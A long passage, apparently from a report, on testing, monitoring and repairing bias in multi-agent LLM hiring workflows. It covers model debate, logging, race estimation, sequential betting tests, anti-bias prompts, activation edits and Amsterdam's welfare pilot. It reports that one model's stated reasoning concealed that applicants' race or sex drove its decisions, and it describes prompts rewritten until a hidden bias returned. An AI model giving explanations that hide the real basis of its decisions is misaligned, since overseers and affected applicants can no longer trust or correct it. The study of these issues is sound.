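The first system had a larger gap than any of its members, and the second had a smaller one. The third matched its least biased member in one format and fell between its members in the other. Madigan and colleagues then compared every system with each of its members. At the median, the system's accuracy gap was 3% smaller than the member's on the income data and 8% smaller on the credit data, but its precision gap was 6% and 10% larger, respectively.

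On the income data, the accuracy gap grew by at least 38% in the 5% of comparisons with the largest increases, and it more than doubled in the top 1%. Madigan and colleagues conclude that organisations cannot predict a system's bias from its members, so they have to test the whole system.

The advice is sound, but these extreme percentages exaggerate the danger of debate. Each one compares the system with a single member, so a member with almost no gap can produce a huge percentage increase. GPT-4o mini had an accuracy gap of 0.052 on the income data. When it debated with Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.108) and GPT-4.1 nano (0.142) in the memory format, the system's gap was 0.121. That is 133% larger than GPT-4o mini's gap, but still smaller than GPT-4.1 nano's.

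The results are less alarming when each system is compared with all its members. The eight credit systems produced 16 results across the two formats. In five, the system's accuracy gap was smaller than that of any member. In the other 11, it fell between those of the least and most biased members. On other measures, some systems were slightly more biased than any of their members.

### Whether 0.133 is really more than 0.109

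The highlighted increase from GPT-4.1's 0.109 to the first system's 0.133 may be due to chance. Madigan and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but their figures allow a rough estimate. About two-thirds of the people in the census dataset are men, so the 488 cases would include roughly 326 men and 162 women. GPT-4.1 was right in 80.5% of cases. With a gap of 0.109, this means about 77% accuracy for one sex and 88% for the other. Taking women as the group with higher accuracy,

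standard error of the gap = √(0.77 × 0.23/326 + 0.88 × 0.12/162) ≈ 0.035

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 0.04 to 0.18. All the gaps in the table fall inside it.

That calculation overstates the uncertainty in comparing GPT-4.1 with the system, because both judged the same people. The gap changes only when one was right and the other wrong. If this happened for 5% of the people, or about 24, the standard error of the change would be about 0.02. The change is 0.024, which could come from four of the women's cases. It would be statistically significant only if GPT-4.1 and the system differed on about eight people or fewer, which is unlikely for a debate among three models that are each wrong about a fifth of the time.

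The study also covers 20 systems, two formats and six measures, so some gaps would rise and others fall by chance even if debate had no effect. Reliably detecting a change of 0.024 would take about 3,000 cases under the same assumptions. The census dataset has 48,841 cases, but each one requires several model calls, and Madigan and colleagues say the expense limited their study.

An accuracy gap can also be misleading as a measure of bias. In the census data, roughly 30% of men and 11% of women earned more than $50,000. A rule that answered "no" for everyone would ignore sex, yet it would be right for 70% of men and 89% of women, a gap of 0.19. Differences in true positive rate better show who loses an opportunity, but they depend on even fewer people, since only about 18 of 162 women would be high earners.

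It is hard to attribute any of these results to model diversity because two comparisons are missing. Madigan and colleagues did not run a debate among three copies of the same model, so they can't separate the effect of mixing models from that of debating. They also told the debating agents to give reasons and the single models not to, so any difference might come from the reasoning, especially since other research has found that asking for a rationale can change bias in hiring.

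### When different models make the same mistakes

A second model can correct the first only if it gets different cases wrong. Bommasani and colleagues warn that models from different companies can still reject the same people, especially if they share training data, an architecture or a base model. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which they cite, Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one benchmark, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same developer tended to share errors, but so did the larger and more accurate models from different developers. An employer that buys the two best models available may therefore find that the second corrects fewer of the first's errors than expected.

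Models that share errors in general don't necessarily share a bias against one group. In the triage study by Young and Matthews, Mistral didn't share DeepSeek's bias against women, although Mistral's ratings were too unstable to be a good check on DeepSeek's. But in the hiring tests by Morla and colleagues, two Claude models and a Llama model all gave White-male-coded names the lowest scores. Adding the Llama model to a Claude workflow could have repeated that pattern, even though different companies developed the models.

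Averaging two models' scores doesn't remove a bias they share. If one model deducts four points from Tariq Hussain and the other deducts two, the average deduction is three, which is worse than using the second model alone. If the second model instead adds two points, the average deduction is one. But opposite biases may not cancel for every applicant or job.

Models can also become less independent when they talk to each other. Madigan and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which agents converged on a biased answer even when researchers had told them to argue for the opposite. In another experiment, a group of agents developed a preference that no agent had shown alone. A second model works better as a check if it scores the application before it sees the first model's score or reasons.

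The check can be a statistical model or a short program instead of another language model. Wu and colleagues found that a biased prediction agent had much less effect in a pipeline that included a conventional statistical model. A short program that checks whether an applicant holds a required licence also makes different mistakes from a language model, because it doesn't react to names or writing style. But a statistical model trained on the company's past hiring decisions could share a language model's bias, since both may have learned it from people.

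### Measuring what the second model adds

The insurance company can find out by running both models separately on its 300 qualified past applications, each in a woman's and a man's version. All 300 applicants are qualified, so every rejection is a mistake. Suppose these are the results:

| | Women's versions | Men's versions |
|---|---|---|
| First model rejects | 60 | 30 |
| Second model rejects | 45 | 24 |
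| Both would reject if their mistakes were independent | 9 | 2.4 |
| Both reject | 33 | 6 |

The third row multiplies the two rejection rates by the number of applications, which for the women's versions is 60/300 × 45/300 × 300. The models share many more mistakes than this. Some of this overlap is expected because some applications are less impressive than others. But each woman's version has the same qualifications as the matching man's version, so the difference between the columns must come from how the models respond to the signal of the applicant's sex.

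The second model is a useful check on ordinary mistakes but a poor check on this bias. Suppose the company sends an application to a recruiter whenever either model accepts it. Of the versions the first model rejected, the second accepts 27 of the 60 women's (45%) and 24 of the 30 men's (80%). Women's versions were rejected twice as often as men's under the first model alone, and are rejected five and a half times as often when both models are used.

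The rule for combining the models matters as much as the choice of models. If either model can reject an applicant alone, the workflow wrongly rejects 72 women's versions and 48 men's, more than the first model did by itself. A company that requires applicants to pass a second model as well will lose more qualified people, however different the models are.

The test also needs a control, because running the first model again would also rescue some versions. If a second run of the first model rescues 20 of the 60 women's versions, a different model that rescues 27 has added only seven. The company should compare a debate among different models with one among copies of a single model, using the same instructions and number of calls.

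The second model is worth adding to the workflow if it recovers more wrongly rejected applications than rerunning the first model does, and if it does so about equally well for every group. If the second model alone has a smaller disparity and predicts job performance as well as the first, the company may do better to replace the first model than to combine them. The company should then repeat the end-to-end test on the arrangement it chooses, using the actual combination rule if it keeps both models.

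## Detecting disparities after deployment

An end-to-end test shows how the workflow behaves on the day of the test. Applicants, software and recruiters change afterwards, so a workflow that passed in March can fail in September even if nobody meant to change how it treats people.

### Why a workflow that passed can fail later

The Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics lists four causes of "bias drift". The first three are changes in the affected population, in the data people supply, and in the relationship between those data and the outcome. The fourth is a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions shape the data it uses later.

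If the insurance company starts advertising to people who are returning to work, many more women will lose a place because of its unchanged deduction for career gaps. Someone may also add a line to the scoring prompt or update the parser, and a supplier may update a hosted model without telling its customers. A recruiter who opened twenty rejected files a month in spring may open none by autumn if the ranking has seemed reliable.

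Memory can cause drift even if nobody changes anything. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that once wrongly guessed that a person was "likely low income" and treated this as fact in every later interaction. The size of the risk depends heavily on the model. In the memory simulations by Ma and colleagues, about three in ten user requests contained a planted prejudice. After 80 interactions, the spread between groups' average scores had grown by 5.65 points on a 100-point scale for DeepSeek-V3.1, but by 0.72 for Claude Haiku 3 with the same memory system. GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash also stayed fairly stable. A company that changes models may therefore change how quickly its agent absorbs prejudice, and a test with empty memory would not detect this.

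### What to log for each decision

The company can trace a disparity to a step only if it recorded what happened there. This is harder when several vendors supply parts of the workflow. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026), a report by the US standards agency NIST, found repeated calls for more guidance on monitoring methods. According to a summary by the consultancy Iason, the report also identifies fragmented logs as a difficulty.

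For each application, the insurance company should keep the following under one case number:

| Record | Contents | Example of what it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The original application, the parsed fields and every message between agents | The parser left foreign qualifications blank |
| Versions | The model, prompt, tool and settings used at each step | A gap began the week a supplier updated its model |
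| Retrieved material | Each document and memory note, with its date and origin | An old memo praised "unbroken service" |
| Tool calls | Requests, results, errors and times | Timeouts affected some CV formats more than others |
| Intermediate results | Every score, pass mark and route | Women scored as well as men but received more questions |
| Human actions | What the recruiter saw, opened and changed | She restored men's files more often than women's |
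| Outcome | The exit, its date, any appeal, and later interview and job results | Many closed files belonged to qualified applicants |

With these records, the company could tell whether the enquiry agent closed the 33 women's files mainly because of the deadline or because it asked women more questions.

### When the company doesn't know applicants' groups

The company can't tell from these records whether a disparity exists unless it also knows which group each applicant belongs to. The simplest way to find out is to ask. The company can put a voluntary form after the application, explain why it is asking, and store the answers separately from the case files.

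Many people won't answer demographic questions. In the pymetrics data, only 40% of applicants had stated their race. This can hide a disparity if the people who answer fare differently from those who don't. Suppose a system shortlists 10% of White applicants and 8 of 100 Black applicants. If 60 of the Black applicants state their race and 6 of them are shortlisted, their measured rate is also 10%, and the impact ratio comes out as 1.0 instead of 0.8. The company should also report the selection rate of people who declined to answer. If it differs from everyone else's, the missing answers may be distorting the impact ratio.

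People may be more willing to state their race if a trusted outside organisation collects the forms. The company sends that organisation case numbers and outcomes and gets back only the totals for each group, so it never learns any individual's race. But the arrangement costs money, the two sets of records have to match, and the organisation still can't count people who don't reply.

The remaining option is to estimate race from other information. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) combines a person's surname and home area with US census tables. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) gives its simplest form, which can be written as

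P(race r | surname s, area g) = P(s | r) × P(r | g) ÷ the sum of the same product over all races

In a simplified case with two groups, suppose 0.6% of Black people and 0.15% of White people have a certain surname, and an applicant with that name lives in an area that is 30% Black and 70% White. Multiplying each group's surname rate by its share of the area's population gives 0.006 × 0.3 = 0.0018 for Black and 0.0015 × 0.7 = 0.00105 for White. The applicant's estimated probability of being Black is 0.0018 ÷ (0.0018 + 0.00105), or about 63%.

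The BISG formula assumes that surname and place of residence are unrelated among people of the same race. *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) shows that this is often false, which makes the race estimates systematically inaccurate. The census surname list also leaves out names held by fewer than 100 people, and many of those names belong to people in minority groups.

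### How errors in inferred race distort a disparity

An analyst can use the 63% probability that the applicant is Black in two ways. *Thresholding* counts the applicant as Black because the probability is above a cut-off such as 50%. *Weighting* adds 0.63 to the count of Black applicants and 0.37 to the count of White applicants.

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) shows how thresholding can exaggerate a gap. In its example, a lender approves all 100 people in a rich area, of whom 70 belong to group A and 30 to group B. It refuses all 100 people in a poor area, where the proportions are reversed. The true approval rates are 70% for group A and 30% for group B, a gap of 40 points. Thresholding by area assigns everyone in the rich area to group A and everyone in the poor area to group B, so the measured gap is 100 points.

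Weighting gives the correct gap of 40 points here because the lender's decision depends only on the area. Suppose instead that a lender approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B in both areas, so the true gap is 20 points. The overall approval rates in the two areas are 54% and 46%. Weighting them by each group's share gives 51.6% for A and 48.4% for B, a measured gap of only 3.2 points.

When Chen and colleagues estimated race from area alone for about 17 million US mortgage applications, thresholding overstated the disadvantage of Black and Hispanic applicants and weighting understated it. Thresholding can err in either direction, however, so the two results are not reliable upper and lower limits.

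*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) tested a correction on North Carolina voters, whose race was known. The true gap between Black and White voters in Democratic registration was 54.6 percentage points. Weighting by BISG probabilities gave an estimate of 24.1 points, and the corrected method gave 48.5. The correction assumes that surname has no effect on the outcome after accounting for race, area and any other recorded characteristics. This assumption is reasonable for party registration, but it fails if a scoring agent penalises particular surnames, which is one of the problems the insurance company wants to detect.

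Weighting may be inaccurate because the agents can see information that the race estimate doesn't use. A CV includes colleges, societies and turns of phrase, and the census has no tables for those. The company could use BISG to decide where to look more closely, but a small estimated gap wouldn't show that the workflow is fair.

Authorities disagree about whether to use such estimates. The Virginia office accepts BISG as an option when real data are missing. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), audited recruitment tools that inferred gender and ethnicity from applications or names. Its *AI in recruitment outcomes report* concludes that the results were not accurate enough to monitor bias, and that providers often lacked a lawful basis and hadn't told candidates. ICO (2024) told the providers to collect accurate information instead.

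Totals can also reveal private information. If only one disabled person applied in May and the May report gives a selection rate for disabled applicants, any reader can tell that person's result. Publishing only running totals doesn't solve this, because a reader can subtract April's total from May's. The company can withhold any figure based on fewer than ten people and add a small group's new results to the running totals only when ten more of its members have applied. This protects applicants but delays the discovery of problems in the groups that are hardest to monitor. If the company estimates race with BISG, it should keep only the totals and delete each person's estimate.

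### False alarms and delay

The Virginia office recommends daily automated checks and monthly formal assessments for high-risk systems. It suggests a warning when the impact ratio falls below 0.85 and an immediate investigation below 0.80. If the company applied these limits to a 40-place shortlist one month at a time, it would get constant false alarms.

Suppose the company recruits once a month from 200 women and 200 men. The table compares a fair workflow with one in which women get an average of 16 of the 40 places, a true impact ratio of 0.67.

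| Months combined | Fair workflow: ratio below 0.80 for either sex | Biased workflow: ratio below 0.80 for women |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 69% |
| 3 | 21% | 86% |
| 6 | 7% | 93% |
| 12 | 1% | 98% |

Combining six months of data removes most of the false alarms, but hundreds of women may have gone through a biased workflow by then. The company can react sooner by monitoring each step, especially the enquiry step, where it takes far fewer cases to detect a gap.

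Checking every month also makes false alarms more likely. If the company runs a separate significance test at the 5% level each month, a fair workflow has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Testing all the data collected so far each month only lowers that chance to about 20%.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, describe a test that stays valid however often someone looks. Imagine a sceptic who starts with $1 and bets that the enquiry step favours men. The company pairs each woman who reaches the step with a man applying for the same job. A result is 1 if the applicant continues and 0 if not, and after each pair

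new balance = old balance × [1 + λ × (man's result − woman's result)]

With λ set to 0.5, the balance grows by 50% when only the man continues, falls by 50% when only the woman does, and otherwise stays the same. If the step treats women and men equally, the sceptic can't expect to make money, and the chance that the balance *ever* reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The company can therefore check after every pair and raise an alarm at $20. Eight pairs in which only the man continues would trigger the alarm, if there were no pairs in which only the woman did.

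A higher alarm level means fewer false alarms and a longer wait. These are rough averages for the number of pairs needed, with men continuing at a rate of 94%:

| Alarm level | Chance of ever raising a false alarm | Pairs needed if 72% of women continue | Pairs needed if 88% of women continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | At most 5% | 39 | 330 |
| $100 | At most 1% | 60 | 500 |
| $400 | At most 0.25% | 78 | 660 |

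About 118 women reach the enquiry step each month, so the company would usually detect the larger gap within the first round, even at $400. The smaller gap would take about three months to detect at $20 and nearly six at $400. The $400 level lets the company monitor 20 combinations of group, step and position while keeping the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%.

Chugg and colleagues also vary the size and direction of the bet as results arrive, and they extend the test to cases where the model or population changes. They tried it on credit, census and insurance data, not on agents. With enough applicants, the basic test will flag even a trivial gap, so they offer a version that ignores differences below a chosen size.

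### A monitoring routine for the hiring example

| Check | When | What triggers action |
|---|---|---|
| Timeouts, blank fields and other errors | Daily | Any rejection that an error caused |
| Rates at each step, by position and group | Monthly report, with the betting test updated after every pair | A balance of $400 |
| Shortlist impact ratio | Monthly, over the last six months | Investigation below 0.85, formal review below 0.80 |
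| Fixed set of matched applications | After every change, and weekly on a small sample | A wider gap than before the change, beyond the noise floor |
| Complaints and appeals | Each one on arrival, with monthly totals by group and step | A confirmed error, or a group with far more complaints than its share of applicants |

The 300 matched applications from the company's bias definition never change, so a new gap in their results must come from the workflow. The weekly sample is needed because a supplier may update a model without notice. The company should run the applications once with the enquiry agent's notes as they were at launch and once with a copy of the current notes. If the gap appears only with the current notes, the agent's memory is the likely cause.

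Comparing these results with the live rates further narrows the possible causes. If women's live selection rate falls but the matched results stay the same, the company should look at who is applying, how quickly they reply and what the recruiters are doing.

Complaints can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, but a rise in complaints can be hard to interpret. The Virginia office recommends a formal audit when the complaint rate rises by 25%. For a company that normally gets eight complaints a month, that means two more, which could easily be due to chance.

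Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, instead test whether a group's share of complaints exceeds its share of the people affected. Suppose applicants over 50 make up 20% of all applicants but at least 35% of complainants, or 1.75 times their share. If they are at most 1.25 times as likely as the average applicant to complain for a given rate of harm, then

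relative rate of harm ≥ 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4

They are harmed at least 40% more often than the average applicant. The assumption about complaining matters a great deal because a group that complains half as readily as others could suffer twice the harm and show no excess of complaints. Rejected applicants also rarely know how others were treated.

Dai and colleagues ran their tests on US reports of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, for which researchers already knew that young men faced a higher risk. A test with only an approximate guarantee against false alarms flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 22 February 2021, after 34 reports. A betting test with an exact guarantee flagged them on 23 March, after 61 reports. With the threshold raised from two to three times these men's expected share of reports, the betting test flagged them on 5 April.

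Appeals provide better evidence about individual cases because someone re-examines the file. The company should record how often each group appeals and how often it wins. If women win 40% of their appeals and men win 10%, the original decisions probably contained more errors against women, although the people who appeal may not be typical.

### The applicants whose work nobody sees

Live monitoring can compare selection rates, but it can't directly measure how many qualified people the workflow rejects. For example, an employer sees how a candidate performs only if it hires that person. Wei (2020) calls this the problem of selective labels in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*.

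Suppose interviews show that 15 of the 17 shortlisted women are qualified. If the workflow rejected another 10 qualified women, its true positive rate for women is 15 out of 25, or 60%. If it rejected 60 qualified women, the rate is 15 out of 75, or 20%. The company's records would look the same in both cases because it interviewed only the shortlisted applicants.

A lottery can help estimate how many qualified applicants the pass mark excludes. Suppose 60 women and 60 men score between 40 and 49, just below the pass mark. The company picks 10 of each at random and interviews them, without telling the interviewers how it chose them. Each person interviewed represents six people in that score range, so if 6 of the women and 3 of the men are qualified, the company would estimate that the pass mark excluded 36 qualified women and 18 qualified men.

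That result could easily be chance. Reliably detecting a difference between 60% and 30% takes about 40 women and 40 men, or four rounds of 20 lottery interviews. The company has time for only 40 interviews a round, so it would need to add 20 more or give half its shortlist to the lottery. Interviewing four people a round by lottery would take up fewer interview slots each round, but it would take 20 rounds. Either way, the company would learn nothing about people who scored 30, and it would see job performance only for those it hired.

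A quicker check is to have two recruiters judge a random sample of rejected applications with the names removed. This takes minutes per file, but the recruiters may share the prejudice the company is trying to find.

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) studied a more systematic approach using past applications to a Fortune 500 firm for jobs in consulting, finance and data science. It compared the firm's recruiters with two statistical models, neither of them a language model. The conventional model chose the applicants who seemed most likely to be hired if interviewed. The exploring model raised the scores of applicants whose prospects were uncertain, to learn from the results.

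| Who chooses | Interviewees who are Black or Hispanic | Interviewees eventually hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Conventional model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

The exploring model's hiring rate was five percentage points lower than the conventional model's, though both models did far better than the recruiters. The models' hiring rates are estimates, because many of the applicants they selected had never been interviewed. Li and colleagues filled in the missing results from interviewed applicants with similar CVs. The estimates would be misleading if recruiters had noticed qualities that the data didn't capture.

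The firm had assigned applications to screeners at random, which made it possible to check this. Applicants who got past strict screeners turned out no better than those who got past lenient ones, so the screeners were probably not spotting hidden talent. The insurance company could also assign files to its recruiters at random and make the same comparison, without a lottery. But hiring decisions still reflect the interviewers' judgement and don't show who would have done the job well.

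Experiments like these carry more risk outside hiring. A lender can approve a few randomly chosen applicants just below its cut-off, but some will default and be left in debt. A hospital can't make urgent patients wait to learn what happens to them. It can only add care, for example by having a nurse reassess a random sample of the patients the workflow rated non-urgent.

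## Remediation and retesting

Suppose the betting test that monitors the insurance company's enquiry step reaches its $400 alarm level because the step keeps closing more women's files than men's. The company then has to begin remediation, which means changing the workflow to remove the disparity, retesting it, and correcting the decisions already made.

### From the alarm to a first repair

An analyst first recounts the closures from the logs, job by job, and looks for duplicate applications and for group data attached to the wrong files. These checks confirm that the agent closed 33 of 118 women's files and 7 of 122 men's.

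The company should limit the harm before it knows the cause. It switches off automatic closing the same day, because a wrongly closed file can lose an applicant a job, while leaving a file open takes the company a few minutes. The other steps keep running. It would suspend the whole workflow if it couldn't isolate the step, or if mistakes were dangerous, as they are in medical triage. The company also saves a complete copy of the faulty version, including the prompts, documents and notes, so that engineers can replay it.

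In this invented case, according to the logs, the agent sent questions to 70 women and 30 men, mostly about career gaps, and 33 of those women and 7 of those men missed the seven-day deadline. If the agent had questioned women as rarely as men, it would have closed about 14 women's files instead of 33. If the women it questioned had missed the deadline at the same rate as men, it would have closed about 16. With both changes, it would have closed about 7.

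The company makes both changes. It stops the questions about gaps and extends the deadline to 14 days, with a reminder. In the next round, 118 women and 122 men again reach the enquiry step, and 112 women and 117 men continue. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 6 percentage points against women to 4 points in their favour, which rules out a gap close to the old 22 points.

But the final shortlist still has 17 women and 23 men. The scoring agent deducts ten points for a career gap, so most of the women who now pass the enquiry step rank too low for the shortlist. The impact ratio at the ranking step has fallen from 1.00 to 0.77, and the ratio for the whole workflow is still 0.74. With counts this small, the difference could be due to chance, but in the matched applications the agent makes the deduction whatever the applicant's name. If the company had retested only the step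 it repaired, it would have closed the case with no more women on the shortlist than before.

### Repairs and how they fail

The company now has to choose a repair for the scoring step. These are the main options:

| Repair | How it works | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Delete group signals | The model never sees the name, photo or age | Proxies such as colleges and career gaps remain |
| Change the criteria | Applicants stop losing points for something the job doesn't require | The new criterion may be another proxy, or a worse guide to performance |
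| Add an anti-bias prompt | An instruction tells the model to ignore group membership | The effect may disappear in a different context |
| Edit internal representations | Software neutralises the model's internal signals for race or sex | It requires access to the model's internals and may change other behaviour |
| Retrain or reweight | The model learns from corrected or rebalanced examples | Mistakes may shift to another group |
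| Change thresholds | A different pass mark changes who continues | The scores stay biased, and separate marks for each group may be unlawful |
| Add guard agents | Other agents inspect a ranking before the workflow uses it | They may miss a small bias or add their own |
| Add human review | A person can overrule the ranking | People tend to follow the ranking |
| Withdraw the system | The organisation stops using it | The process that replaces it may also be biased |

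Deleting names would not help here, because the gap lowers the score by ten points whatever the applicant's name. But it can work well when the name causes the disparity. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, had five models score 60 Japanese-format CVs under 12 pairs of male and female names. CVs with women's names scored an average of 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. When a filter replaced the names with a placeholder, almost all of that difference disappeared.

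That was bound to happen, because the two versions of each CV were then identical. The result shows that the filter caught every name, but not that the remaining text was free of proxies. The filter also caused GPT-4o to refuse to score 42% of the applications that contained the placeholder. A workflow that treated a refusal as a low score would reject those applicants for no reason.

A lower pass mark would not help either. It would send more women with career gaps to the ranking agent, which would still have only 40 places.

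### Anti-bias prompts and internal edits

The easiest fix is to add a sentence to the prompt telling the model not to discriminate. Studies from 2023 found that such instructions nearly eliminated bias in simple tests. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) checked whether the instructions still worked with a more realistic prompt. They changed the names and pronouns on real IT résumés to signal Black or White and male or female applicants, then asked models whether to interview each one. They tried four anti-bias instructions, from a short legal reminder to several paragraphs on fair hiring, and averaged the results.

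Karvonen and Marks tested four open models with a simple prompt and found racial gaps of less than 2 percentage points in interview rates. They then added the employer's name, job locations and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page, and kept the anti-bias instructions. All four models became biased, and the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no.

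Asking these commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Whenever bias appeared, it favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. The researchers suspected that the diversity language in Meta's text caused the bias, but the bias remained about as large after they deleted that language.

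The models' stated reasons did not reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the signal of race or sex changed, but its reasoning never mentioned either. In one example, it accepted "Tamika Williams" and described her government experience as transferable. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, and gave as one reason that his experience was mostly in government and the military. An employer checking these explanations for bias would find nothing wrong with either explanation.

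Karvonen and Marks then tried to remove the model's internal signals for race and sex. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. The edit works as follows:

1. Run the model on texts that signal one group and texts that signal the other, and average the activations for each.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by its usual variation, and scale the result to a length of one. This gives a direction, u, that separates the two groups.
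3. Measure where each group's average lies along u, and take the midpoint, b.
4. While the model reads an application, move every activation to that midpoint.

If v is the original activation and v·u is its position along the direction, the edited activation is

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

If one group averages 8 along this direction and the other averages 2, the edit sets every application to the midpoint, 5, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The researchers did this for race and sex together, at every layer. They chose the midpoint because setting the position to zero left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

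The edit also worked on real résumés, although the directions had been found using invented texts. It worked even when the only clue to race was membership of a college alumni network, such as Howard's or Georgetown's. This clue had produced gaps of up to 7.6 points. After the edit, the gaps were typically below 1 point and always below 2.5.

The edit had some drawbacks. The table shows scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the share of applicants accepted in the realistic setting.

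| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to the removal of bias, but this can't easily explain Gemma-3 12B's rise of 13.5 points. The open models' racial gaps were at most 11 points in this setting, so raising White applicants to the Black applicants' rate would have added only about 5.5 points to the average. The edit probably also made the model more lenient, so an employer would have to recheck its pass marks.

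The study covered only Black and White applicants and only men and women. Its prompts had no detailed job description, and nobody tested the edit in a workflow with several agents. The edit requires access to a model's internals, so an employer that rents a closed model can't apply it.

Later studies support the doubts about prompts. When Hoffstedde and colleagues told their models to disregard names and gender, the gap fell only from 0.16 to 0.14 points, a change within the margin of error. They tested only one wording of the instruction. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), no anti-bias prompt worked consistently, and asking for reasons made models up to 40% less likely to hire anyone.

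*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) examined a related technique that pushes a model's internal activations in a chosen direction instead of fixing them at a midpoint. Across 67 behaviours in three open models, changing one behaviour often changed others. It also found that these side effects can be forecast, which could help a company decide what to retest.

In the preliminary draft *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested mortgage decisions on 1,500 pairs of applications that differed only in racially associated names. Gemma-3 12B approved both groups at similar rates, but its internal signal for race grew stronger through most of its layers. Adding an amplified version of that signal at certain layers reversed nearly all decisions of some kinds. The researchers multiplied the signal by up to 40, so this result doesn't show that the signal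 affects ordinary decisions. But they also had another model rewrite the prompt until the bias returned, and the rewritten prompts never openly asked for biased decisions. A clean result on a name-swap test therefore applies only to the prompt the company tested.

### Reweighting and Amsterdam's welfare pilot

An organisation that trains its own model can change how much the model learns from each past case. The standard form of reweighting gives each record the weight

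weight = share of records from the group × share of records with the outcome ÷ share of records with both

Suppose women made up 40% of past applicants, 32% of all applicants were hired, and hired women made up 8% of all applicants. Each hired woman gets a weight of 0.4 × 0.32 ÷ 0.08, or 1.6, and each hired man gets 0.8. In the reweighted data, women and men have the same hiring rate.

Reweighting helps if past recruiters wrongly rejected women, but it can do harm if the groups really differ. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, simulated accurate medical records in which a condition was more common in a minority group (13.5%) than in the majority (10%). Reweighting made the two groups' rates of missed cases more equal, but about three-quarters of the improvement came from missing more cases in the minority group. That group's rate of missed cases rose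 by 6 percentage points, or about 82 extra missed cases for every 10,000 members. Overall accuracy barely changed, so anyone who checked only accuracy and the gap between the groups would have called the repair a success. The pattern held for six kinds of classifier, none of them a language model.

Amsterdam tried reweighting on Smart Check, a statistical model, not a language model, that scored welfare applications to decide which ones needed investigation. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 features, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out nationality, sex and age. The city defined bias as a difference between groups in the share of applicants the model wrongly flagged.

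Amsterdam first ran the model on recent applications without any consequences for the applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the original model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. But the bias ran against Dutch applicants when measured by the share of flags that were wrong, which was 39.6% for Dutch applicants and 33.3% for non-Dutch ones.

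The city also measured its caseworkers, a comparison that few organisations make. They were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To repair the model, the city reweighted the training data by nationality. Among people whose applications had needed investigation, it gave non-Western nationals less weight and Western nationals more, and it did the opposite among everyone else. The gap by nationality almost disappeared. But the model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often, and that gap grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that the repair did not guarantee fair treatment for combinations such as migrant women.

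In 2023 the city ran the repaired model on nearly 1,600 live applications. It now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also sent more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding those who warranted it. According to *Researchworthiness*, the system's public entry in the city's Algorithm Register, an employee checked each flag before a full investigation, so a wrong flag did not always lead to one.

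Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people on benefits. A low threshold could explain the extra flags, but not why the bias changed direction. Chance may have contributed to the change. If women made up half of the applicants and the model wrongly flagged 15% of everyone, a 22% difference between the sexes gives a z of 1.7, which is not significant. If the model wrongly flagged 30%, z is 2.6, which is significant.

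The project's manager wanted about another year to improve the model, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found such a biased algorithm hard to justify. I think he was right to stop using it on real applicants, since it had neither reduced investigations nor found errors better. But withdrawing a system is a complete repair only if the process that replaces it is fairer, and the city returned to its caseworkers, whose decisions it knew to be biased, without a plan to correct them.

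### Guard agents and human reviewers

Pesare and colleagues propose guard agents that would catch bias while the workflow runs. In their hiring example, the system ranks a man above a woman whose experience fits the job better. A guard for gender bias flags the ranking, and a recruiter chooses the woman. This is a design scenario, and they report no test of it.

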